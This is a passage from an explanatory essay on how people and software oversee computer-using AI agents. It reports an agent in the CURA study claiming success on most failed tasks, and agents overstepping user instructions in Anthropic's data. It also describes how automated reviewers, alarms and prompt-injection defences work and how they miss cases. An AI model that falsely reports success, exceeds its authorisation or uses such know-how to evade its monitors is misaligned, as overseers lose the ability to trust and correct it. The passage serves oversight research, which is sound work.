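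The same list could stay on the screen while the agent works. Magentic-UI's progress bar counts completed steps, which may have little to do with how close the agent is to the right result. A list of requirements would show which parts of the result are already in place. At the order summary for the parking permit, it might look like this:

> Renew the parking permit for KLM 482 for one year
>
> - Plate is KLM 482: met, shown on the order summary.
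> - Permit lasts one year: met, shown on the order summary.
> - Payment accepted: not reached yet.
> - Receipt saved: not reached yet.
>
> I'm assuming automatic renewal stays on, as the site set it. Do you want to change this before payment?

During a run, the display also needs a "not reached yet" label, because "unknown" should mean that the agent has looked and found nothing. A requirement that was met earlier can stop being met. For example, if the agent goes back to correct the plate and the site resets the permit to one month, the software has to check the second line again and remove the mark.

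Timing matters more here than in the experiments, because nearly all the tasks in the three studies were requests for information, and a wrong answer about ticket prices does no harm until someone acts on it. A list that showed the automatic renewal only after the agent had paid would come too late to prevent the mistake.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest an overview of this kind that is always visible and updates as the agent progresses. Their participants wanted to add, reject and change requirements during planning, and to change assumptions afterwards. The researchers also propose letting users separate strict requirements from preferences, and return to an earlier point in the run, change one choice and continue from there.

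None of the three studies tested the list during a run. In the second and third, the agent had always finished before the participant saw anything. A supervisor watching ticks appear one by one might notice a problem sooner, or might become more confident with each tick and look less closely at the payment at the end.

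## Having software watch the agent and call a person

A person has to read plans, approval requests and lists of requirements. In the fifth view, software does the routine reading. An automated reviewer, usually another model, judges the agent's actions and allows them, blocks them or calls a person.

A person might follow the 40 clicks of a permit renewal, but not the thousands of actions an agent can take in a day. Software can check each action before it happens, and its checking doesn't get worse over a long session, whereas Anthropic's paid testers seemed to become less careful. If software handles the clear cases, the person can save their attention for questions it can't answer, such as whether this user wants automatic renewal.

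### What Anthropic's reviewer reads and blocks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer, which is a Claude model. Actions that only read something, such as searching a file, go ahead without review. Edits inside the user's project, where the user can inspect the changes afterwards, also skip review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer.

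The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't get an action approved by claiming that the user has already agreed. The reviewer also doesn't receive the contents of web pages and files, which keeps injected instructions away from it. A separate program scans for those. When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the explanations and contents, the reviewer became worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions.

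The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing checks on shared systems. The reviewer also checks whether the user authorised the action. For example, a user who says "cancel my job" hasn't authorised the agent to delete the job with the most similar name, because that job may belong to someone else.

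A block doesn't normally interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running where there is nobody to ask, it ends the session. Users can also write rules that always block certain actions or always require their approval. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that these rules apply before an action reaches the reviewer.

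The reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, which the company counts as false alarms. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The company acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully checks every action.

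### Automated review in the browser

Anthropic now uses the same mechanism in its browser extension. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the reviewer checks actions such as opening a new website or entering text against the user's original request. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that automatic approval is the default when the extension's side panel runs as a Cowork session, and that after repeated blocks the user goes back to approving each step. Entering sensitive information needs the user's permission in every mode. Claude doesn't make purchases, so someone renewing a parking permit would have to pay themselves.

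Clicks are harder to review than shell commands, because a command that deletes a file usually names the file. If the browser reviewer had only the information that Claude Code's reviewer has, it would see a request to renew a permit for one year and a click that seemed to fit, but not the ticked renewal box. A reviewer that could read the page might find the box, but it would also be exposed to any instructions an attacker had hidden there.

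The published tests of the browser reviewer cover such attacks. Without extra safeguards, 3.8 per cent of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded. With the scanning program and the reviewer switched on, none did, although Anthropic reports that 0.3 per cent still succeeded against another model, Claude Fable 5. These results don't show whether the reviewer notices a harmful setting on an honest-looking page.

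OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both companies' coding tools on 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each ten times with the same browser connection. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had very little to improve. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and the test didn't include the safeguards in either company's own browser extension.

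Google's developer tool and Microsoft's Magentic-UI also use software to judge individual actions, and both can send a doubtful action straight to the user for approval. Auto mode usually has the agent look for another way first.

### Harm in real sessions

The main evidence from ordinary use is the comparison of flagged sessions, in which manual approval did worse than auto mode (6.3 per cent against 2.4). The sessions came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated harm from 0 to 10 and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a harm rating of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

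Because users chose their own mode, the difference may reflect the kind of work they were doing. Developers who work on live systems may prefer manual approval, and their agents' mistakes are more likely to be serious. That would make manual approval look worse even if the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode could also look worse than it is if people chose it for long tasks, which gave the agent more opportunities to do harm.

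The percentages are also shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, not of all sessions. If the system flagged many auto mode sessions because an agent attempted something dangerous that the reviewer then blocked, these harmless sessions would lower the auto mode percentage without making any other session safer.

Anthropic nevertheless judged its evidence strong enough to make auto mode the default in Claude Code and to announce the same default for most of its apps.

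### How many calls would be false

A reviewer that is rarely wrong can still raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful, and the reviewer calls a person whenever it flags one. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 5 per cent of harmful ones, it makes about 50 false calls and 5 correct ones. More generally, if r is the share of actions that are harmful, f the share of harmless actions it flags and m the share of harmful actions it misses, then

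share of calls that are correct = r(1 − m) ÷ [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f].

The table applies this to Anthropic's published error rates. Anthropic's reviewer first runs a fast filter that flags any doubtful action, then uses slower reasoning to check only the flagged actions.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | False calls | Correct calls | Calls that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
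| Illustration | 5% | 5% | 50 | 4.8 | 91% |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 85 | 4.7 | 95% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 4 | 4.2 | 49% |

For every 1,000 actions, the second stage removes about 81 false calls but misses an extra 0.5 harmful actions on average. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured false alarms and misses on different sets of actions, and the rate of 5 harmful actions in 1,000 is invented. If only one action in 2,000 were harmful, about nine in ten calls would be false even with both stages.

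Still, a good reviewer can make a person's check much more valuable. In this calculation, a flag from the reviewer raises the chance that an action is harmful from 0.5 per cent to about 51 per cent. Under the earlier rule for deciding when to check, that raises the value of a check from $1 to about $102, assuming a possible loss of $400 and an even chance that the person spots the problem.

Auto mode calls people even less often than the table suggests, because a single block only makes the agent try again. If false blocks occurred independently in 0.4 per cent of actions, the chance that a given three consecutive actions would all be wrongly blocked would be about 6 in 100 million. False blocks aren't independent in practice, since an agent may respond to a block by trying something similar, but three in a row are still much stronger evidence of a problem than one. The drawback is that the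 person isn't alerted when the reviewer lets a harmful action through.

### Alarms that accumulate evidence

Some runs go wrong without any single action that a reviewer would block. An agent may enter the same number plate ten times, for instance, and each attempt would look harmless. To detect this, software can keep a running score using the cumulative sum rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954:

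S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

Here x measures how unusual the latest step looks compared with steps in successful runs. The software adds x to the score S and subtracts a fixed allowance k, so that small variations don't build up. The score can't fall below zero, which prevents a long trouble-free period from hiding problems that follow it. With invented values of x, k = 0.5 and h = 3, a run on the permit website might go like this:

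| Step | What the agent does | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the permit page | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Waits for a slow sign-in | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Enters the number plate | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | Gets an error and tries again | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Enters the same plate again | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | Announces a new approach but repeats the click | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 7 | Gets the same error | 1.4 | 3.7, alarm |

The slow sign-in looks about as unusual as the later failures, so an alarm set to respond to any step above 1.25 would have gone off needlessly at step 2. With a cumulative sum, the sign-in stops counting once the next step goes normally, and the alarm goes off only if the trouble persists.

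*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an alarm of this kind on an agent built on qwen3.7-plus. The agent attempted 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and fully solved 290. In 64 of the 71 failures it claimed success at the end, and it never used the command for declaring failure. Its reasoning often showed that it was struggling. In one run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" but still reported the task as done.

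CURA calculates x from six signals, including how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working", how much text the agent produces and whether it has stopped reaching new screens. The researchers set the threshold h using only successful runs, to keep false alarms below a chosen limit. This method doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect any particular share of failures.

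With the limit at 10 per cent, the alarm went off in 30 of the 71 failed runs (42.3 per cent), a median of 31 steps before the run ended. It also went off in 19 of the 290 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 6.6 per cent, so about three in five alarms were correct. That share depends on how often the agent fails, which here was about one task in five. If the agent failed one task in fifty and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, nearly nine in ten alarms would be false.

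CURA's alarm typically came 31 steps before the end of a failed run, but the median failed run lasted only 23 steps, so the alarm mostly caught long ones. It detected 17 of the 28 failures in tasks that involved several programs, but two of the nine in browser tasks. A much simpler alarm based on the amount of text the agent produced detected 34 per cent of failures at a similar false-alarm rate. CURA detected 41 per cent when Kumar and colleagues measured false alarms on successful runs they hadn't used to set the threshold.

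The alarm also missed errors that didn't disrupt the agent's work. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about style, and nothing in its behaviour looked unusual. A permit renewal with the renewal box left ticked would look just as normal. When the researchers gave their agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled, so someone would have to recalibrate the alarm's threshold after such a change.

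CURA's overseer was a model, Claude Opus 5, not a person. When the agent retried 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive alarm threshold, the alarm called the overseer 38 times. The overseer read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen, then sent a correction or ordered a new plan. The agent solved 23 of the 70 tasks, although Kumar and colleagues consider 13 of these successes consistent with ordinary variation between attempts. The study had no comparison group in which the overseer stepped in at random moments, so it can't show how much the alarm's timing helped.

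An alarm isn't always a reason to stop the agent. When the threshold was set for about 10 per cent false alarms, ending every run at the alarm would have lowered the share of solved tasks from 80.3 to 72.3 per cent, because some of those runs had nothing wrong with them or would have recovered.

### Predicting when a user would step in

Software can also learn when users want to be involved. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 400 web sessions containing over 4,200 actions by people and an agent. Each of the 20 participants did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the participant could let it continue, pause it or take over.

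Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent through difficult parts of a page, or because it was doing something they didn't want. The researchers grouped them by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they handed control back:

| Style | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely steps in |
| Hands-on | Steps in often, and regularly swaps control with the agent |
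| Collaborative | Steps in selectively and early, then returns control |
| Takeover | Steps in rarely and late, then usually finishes the task alone |

The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, and 20 people are too few to show that most users fit one of these four.

They then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the participant would step in. Each model received the actions so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma, was right at 85.3 per cent of the 251 test steps. A program that never called the user would have scored the same, because participants stepped in at only 37 of those steps. Before training, the same Gemma model called the user at nearly every step and scored 61.4 percentage points lower.

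The published precision and recall imply that the trained model correctly predicted eight of those 37 interventions and raised eight false alarms. One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted 21 but raised about 74 false alarms.

A model trained on when users step in would reproduce their oversights even if it predicted their behaviour perfectly, because users don't always step in when they should. If they habitually overlook pre-ticked boxes, the model learns not to call them at a page that has one.

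Guo and colleagues also put their models into a live agent that called the user only when it predicted an intervention. Sixteen people used it and answered six questions about its usefulness. Their ratings averaged 36.8 per cent higher than earlier ratings of the original agent. Only four had used both versions, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a version. The ratings suggest that people liked having fewer interruptions, but they don't show whether the agent made fewer mistakes.

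### What the person needs to know when called

The main objection to calling people only occasionally is that they arrive without context. Someone who hasn't followed the run doesn't know what the agent has already submitted, what it has tried or why the software called them. By then, they may also have forgotten exactly what they asked the agent to do.

Supporters of automated review can reply that the alert can supply this information. After three blocks, auto mode could show the three blocked actions, the reason for each block and the user's original request. The reviewer already sends these reasons to the agent. An alert could also list everything the agent has changed so far, so the user wouldn't have to reconstruct the run from its trace.

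An alert from an alarm like CURA can include less information. Kumar and colleagues found that its signals could barely distinguish failures that a better plan would fix from other failures. The alert could report that the agent had returned to the same screen five times, but the person would still have to work out why.

A clear alert may not be enough either. In Yan's study, people approved nearly half of the overreaching requests that an automated reviewer passed to them, even though the requests were plainly worded.

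An alert can't include information that nobody has thought of yet. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues often left out preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent doing something they didn't want. A user who isn't watching misses that chance. They would learn about automatic renewal, for example, only if the software was already set to ask about yearly charges.

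## Whether supervisors recognise the moment that needs them

A user may look straight at the ticked renewal box and still let the agent continue. Researchers disagree about why supervisors let risky actions through. Some think supervisors lack the information or controls they need to step in, while others think supervisors often see the action but take it for a routine step. Fuller displays and better controls would help in the first case, but they would do little for someone who sees the ticked box and finds nothing unusual about it.

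The disagreement depends on the difference between visibility and recognition. Scrolling down makes the box visible, but the supervisor recognises the problem only when they realise the next click needs a decision.

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that supervisors lack information and control. They say a person can step in usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing and can direct it. Product makers tend to add confirmation prompts and pause buttons instead of a usable account of the agent's work, because prompts and buttons are easier to build. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the test, and the researchers found the error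 only when they examined the agent's steps.

Chen and colleagues' survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents* also treats oversight mainly as something designers provide. It recommends previewing the plan, confirming steps, letting the user interrupt or take over, explaining actions, and preferring reversible actions such as saving a draft.

Other evidence suggests that being able to see what an agent is doing isn't enough for people to recognise when to step in. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students watched a general-purpose agent and reacted to what it did, but it still sent an email they hadn't authorised, which nearly all of them regretted. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) reports that people are susceptible to many of the same page-based attacks as agents. Supervisors can also narrow their attention to whatever the agent has selected, as some of Tang and colleagues' participants did.

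### Preventing problems and catching them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants in a live web environment. Depending on the strategy, the agent asked for approval only before risky actions, asked before every action, carried out a plan under the participant's supervision, or combined these approaches. The tasks contained privacy problems, prompt injections and deceptive designs.

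The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often participants encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. With the plan-based strategies, the agent took problematic actions less often, but participants didn't become correspondingly better at stepping in when it did. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. Differences that depended on the situation were clearest in how much participants trusted the agent.

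Participants' accounts suggest that whether they stepped in depended both on which controls they had and on whether they could tell during the run that a risky moment called for their judgement. This supports the view that people can have a control and fail to see when to use it, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

The two measures in this study need different denominators. Researchers can record whether a problem occurred in every run, but they can record whether someone corrected it only in the runs where one surfaced. If a plan keeps the agent away from the renewal page altogether, nobody can tell whether the supervisor would have noticed the box. The chance that a run ends in harm is therefore

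P(harm) = P(problem occurs) × [1 − P(supervisor corrects it | problem occurs)].

The second factor can be misleading when one strategy prevents more problems than another. In a hypothetical example, supervisors always correct 80 per cent of obvious problems and 20 per cent of subtle ones, and planning prevents 30 obvious problems in every 100 runs but no subtle ones.

| | Without planning | With planning |
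|---|---|---|
| Obvious problems | 40 | 10 |
| Subtle problems | 40 | 40 |
| Problems corrected | 40 of 80 (50%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Runs that end in harm | 40 | 34 |

The correction rate falls from 50 to 32 per cent even though the supervisors are as good as before and fewer runs end in harm. A low correction rate under a plan-based strategy could partly reflect this selection of cases. The estimate also becomes less certain as the strategy prevents more problems, because supervisors have fewer chances to step in. A fairer test of recognition would be to plant the same problem in every participant's run, whatever the plan said.

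### Checking without finding the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in this way, though in programming rather than web tasks. They distinguish perceived oversight (how confident people are and how thoroughly they think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they do to check) and effective oversight (whether they find and fix the error).

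Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed some automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect, in the other two. The introductory instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent. They wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures.

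Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. They failed to fix the other 43, and after 34 of those tasks they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks, so inaction explains few of the failures.

| Where the attempt ended | Number of tasks |
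|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Recognised and fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 |

One task was to write a program that totalled members' charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might miss this error, as might a sensible test of cancelled charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

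These results partly support both sides of the disagreement. The faulty code was on the screen throughout, so every participant had access to it. But participants who had produced a result that exposed the defect recognised the problem in 30 of 35 cases. Only five failures fit the simplest version of the claim that people see evidence of an error and take it for normal. In 34 other failures, the participant never reached evidence that would have exposed the defect.

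This is another reason to show supervisors a consequence that would look wrong to them, rather than just more of the page. On the permit page, "You will pay $800 over the next two years" would help a supervisor notice the problem with the renewal box, as the zero-total test did with the refund.

Dissanayake and colleagues found no dependable sign of effective oversight in participants' eye movements or physiological measures. Overall, people made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. But the 16 who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute when they fixed the defect. Heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish fixing a defect from missing it. Adding gaze tracking to watch mode could therefore show that a supervisor was looking at the page, but not that they understood it.

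Time on task was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants recognised the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. When they recognised it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time may have gone on repairing the defect, so a timer wouldn't be a reliable test either.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they interpreted their findings better, and more of their checks seemed to address the right risk. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

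Participants also seemed briefly more attentive after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence that a single success makes people relax again.

### From code to web pages

Web tasks are harder to supervise than these programming tasks. A programmer can run code with different inputs, but a supervisor can't submit a payment just to find out what the button does. The programming tasks also came with a written list of requirements, whereas the user who asked for a one-year permit never mentioned automatic renewal.

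Web pages can also be easier to judge than code. In the task participants found hardest, the program used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", and they fixed it in one of 12 attempts. Most people would find a sentence about yearly charges on a web page easier to understand. Success rates on the other tasks reached 75 per cent, so the overall rate of 39 per cent describes this set of defects and can't be used as an estimate for websites.

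The gap between checking and checking effectively is more likely to carry over. At the permit page, a conscientious supervisor might confirm the number plate, the price and the web address, which are all real risks, and feel confident without considering the risk that mattered, which is what happens in a year's time.

Knowledge of the task probably matters on the web too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that someone who often uses a browser agent may not notice what is odd about a permit form.

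### Better judgement or just more caution

A supervisor can catch more harmful actions by stopping more actions of every kind, without getting better at recognising harmful ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose using signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person tells harmful cases from harmless ones, from response bias, which is their general readiness to call something harmful.

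If H is the share of harmful actions that a supervisor stops and F is the share of harmless actions that they stop, the usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The following figures are invented.

| Supervisor | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
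| With the ordinary display | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| After a general warning about agents | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| With a display of later consequences | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |

The warning helps people catch as many harmful actions as the improved display does, but it doubles the number of needless stops. Over the 39 harmless actions in the permit renewal, people would make about 16 needless stops instead of eight. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Such caution may protect people without making them better at choosing which action to question.

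Researchers need to record how often people stop harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, because counting only the dangerous actions people reject can't show whether they are using judgement or just being cautious. It is also unclear which of the two led supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study to avoid some of the traps.

### Adding reasons and projected outcomes

Researchers who study military robots have tested whether an agent's reasons and predictions help people make that distinction. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of information, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An agent renewing the parking permit might provide them like this:

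| Level | What the display adds | On the permit page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, plan and current action | "Continuing to payment for a one-year permit, with automatic renewal on." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "I left renewal on because the site had already ticked it." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how certain it is | "The city will probably charge you another $400 next year." |

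Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants in a simulation directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

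Participants made better decisions about the agent's recommendations as the display added reasons and then projected outcomes. They took no longer to decide, and their workload didn't increase. Their trust in the agent also rose, in this case along with the quality of their decisions.

Extra information can make supervision worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright and colleagues had people supervise a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Seeing the agent's reasoning made participants less complacent, but when the display also included ambiguous information, complacency rose again and performance fell.

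These findings are more encouraging than those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who found that a fuller display for a web agent raised confidence without meaningfully improving accuracy. One possible reason is that the designers of a military simulation know which facts matter to each decision, while a web agent's designer doesn't know what the city's permit page will contain. An agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight also gives people good reason to examine each recommendation, unlike one that is nearly always right.

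Passi and Singh recommend "actionable" transparency, which means showing the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time, instead of everything the agent does. They cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A supervisor who could see every message would still struggle to find the one that mattered.

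A researcher in the biology laboratory has a better cue. To check an analysis of walking flies, the researcher looks at two lines on a graph, one for a left leg and one for a right. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the lines don't, the researcher can see at a glance, without reading the code, that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

Each cue reveals only some kinds of failure. The two lines on the graph would still alternate if the software had shifted every label one video frame too early or too late. Similarly, a line showing future charges would reveal automatic renewal but not a checkbox that let the city sell the user's contact details.

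### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current agent designs erode the abilities a supervisor needs to recognise a problem. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's point in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their job, yet still have to handle the rare cases the machine can't.

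People normally learn a task and keep up their skills by searching, comparing and deciding, but agents do this work instead. The supervisor gets less practice and has to follow long records and answer repeated requests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight therefore makes people worse supervisors, and they expect tired supervisors to rely on quick impressions, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent.

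Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals rewards the agent for producing more of them, which encourages even less scrutiny. They present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

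The evidence for the rest of their argument is uneven. They cite research on overreliance and loss of skill, complaints from software developers, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this concerns people who used AI to produce work, so it doesn't establish that supervising a computer-using agent for several months makes someone worse at supervising it.

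Some evidence suggests that people can learn to supervise if they find out when they were wrong. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed nearly twice the share of silent defects after seeing their first results. Frequent users of agents also did no worse than the others, but they may have been better programmers to begin with, which could hide a loss of skill.

People can also arrange their work to require less vigilance. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents relatively small tasks, which made later review easier and live monitoring optional. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

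Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. Delayed feedback may be another difficulty. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study learned about their mistakes within the hour, but someone who overlooks an automatic renewal may not find out for a year and may never connect the charge with the agent.

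Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals address this lack of feedback. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output and tell supervisors which ones they missed. It could ask supervisors to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, or have them regularly do the task without AI. It could also schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and avoid appointing a supervisor who benefits from approving the work. The researchers acknowledge that measuring supervisors' attention is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may misuse the results.

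These measures best suit staff who supervise agents in work they used to do themselves. Someone who renews a parking permit once a year has little skill to lose and no employer to arrange training. For that person, a display that makes the yearly charge obvious is a more realistic safeguard.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and in listed areas including employment, education, credit, essential public services and law enforcement, so it doesn't include every computer-using agent.

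An agent that renews its user's own parking permit would normally fall outside these categories. One that filters job applications on a recruitment website would normally fall within them. The provider of that agent would have to enable the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What Article 14 asks | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Notice that it has skipped applications in an unusual file format |
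| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Keep checking after a long run of sensible rejections |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that "not shortlisted" may mean it couldn't open the CV |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Intervene or stop it safely | End the run without leaving some rejection emails sent and others unsent |

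Article 14 requires controls and interpretable information, and it also calls for conditions in which people can detect anomalies and resist overreliance. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness of overreliance may be the hardest of these abilities to turn into better decisions. Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the automatic checks and still be incorrect, yet many still stopped at general checks. A warning on the recruitment agent's screen could satisfy a reader of Article 14 without helping anyone recognise a wrongly rejected applicant.

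These duties don't apply yet. Most of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2026 (Schloss Dagstuhl, *Can there be oversight for AI*). The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which are expensive and depend on the setting. For the recruitment agent, a checklist could confirm that the screen has a stop button and that staff have attended training. An experiment could place wrongly rejected applicants among ordinary cases and count how many the staff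 reinstate and how many correct rejections they overturn. The employer might have to repeat the experiment whenever the agent's model or the recruitment website changed.

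## Whether the display should rest on the agent's account or on an independent record

A display can warn the supervisor about a yearly charge only if it has a source for that fact. Most of the displays described so far get their information from the agent, which writes the plan, the list of assumptions, the note beside a click explaining its purpose, and the message that the task is finished.

Designers who favour the agent's account can fairly say that it is the only source for what the agent is trying to do. A recording of the permit page would show the agent clicking "Continue", but not why it left the box ticked.

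A supervisor who sees only the agent's account can't catch an error that the agent hasn't noticed or doesn't report, which is the argument for an independent record. In the failed pizza order, for example, the log didn't match the cart.

### Three sources of information

The agent's account is everything it writes about its work, from its reason for a click to its final report. The browser's record consists of the structure of each page, the values in its forms and the requests the browser sends to the website. A separate model can read either or both and infer something that neither contains, for example that a ticked box will lead to a second payment next year.

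A supervisor can learn something about the agent's intent, its progress and the risk of its next action from either the agent's own account or an independent record, but the two can fail in different ways.

| | Agent's account | Browser's record | Separate model's inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | States the goal directly, but may leave out what drove the choice | Shows actions without reasons | Suggests a likely goal, but may supply a sensible reason that the agent never had |
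| Progress | Lists what is done and what remains, but may be wrong about both | Shows what the agent entered and sent, but not everything the site did with it | Matches the evidence to the user's requirements, but may misread a page |
| Risk | Gives the expected effect, but omits settings the agent overlooked | Shows the settings and amounts about to go to the site, but not what they mean | Explains the likely consequence, but may be wrong about this site's rules |

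None of these sources is completely independent. The browser's record doesn't depend on the agent, but it depends on the website, which controls what the page displays. A separate model that reads the agent's explanation may repeat the agent's mistake, and Anthropic withholds those explanations from its automated reviewer so that they can't influence it.

### Building a record of state changes

A state change is what an action alters in the world, such as an order placed or a setting saved. Nobody on the supervisor's side can see one inside the city's computers, but everything the agent does on the city's website passes through a browser that the supervisor, or a company they use, controls. Cloudflare, for instance, records changes to the DOM during a session, and planned to let developers inspect the DOM at any point in the recording.

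Software that keeps an independent record first identifies the control the agent used. It takes the coordinates or reference the agent used, finds the matching entry in the accessibility tree, and stores its role, name and state, such as button, "Continue" and enabled. If several buttons share a name, it adds the row or heading that the button belongs to.

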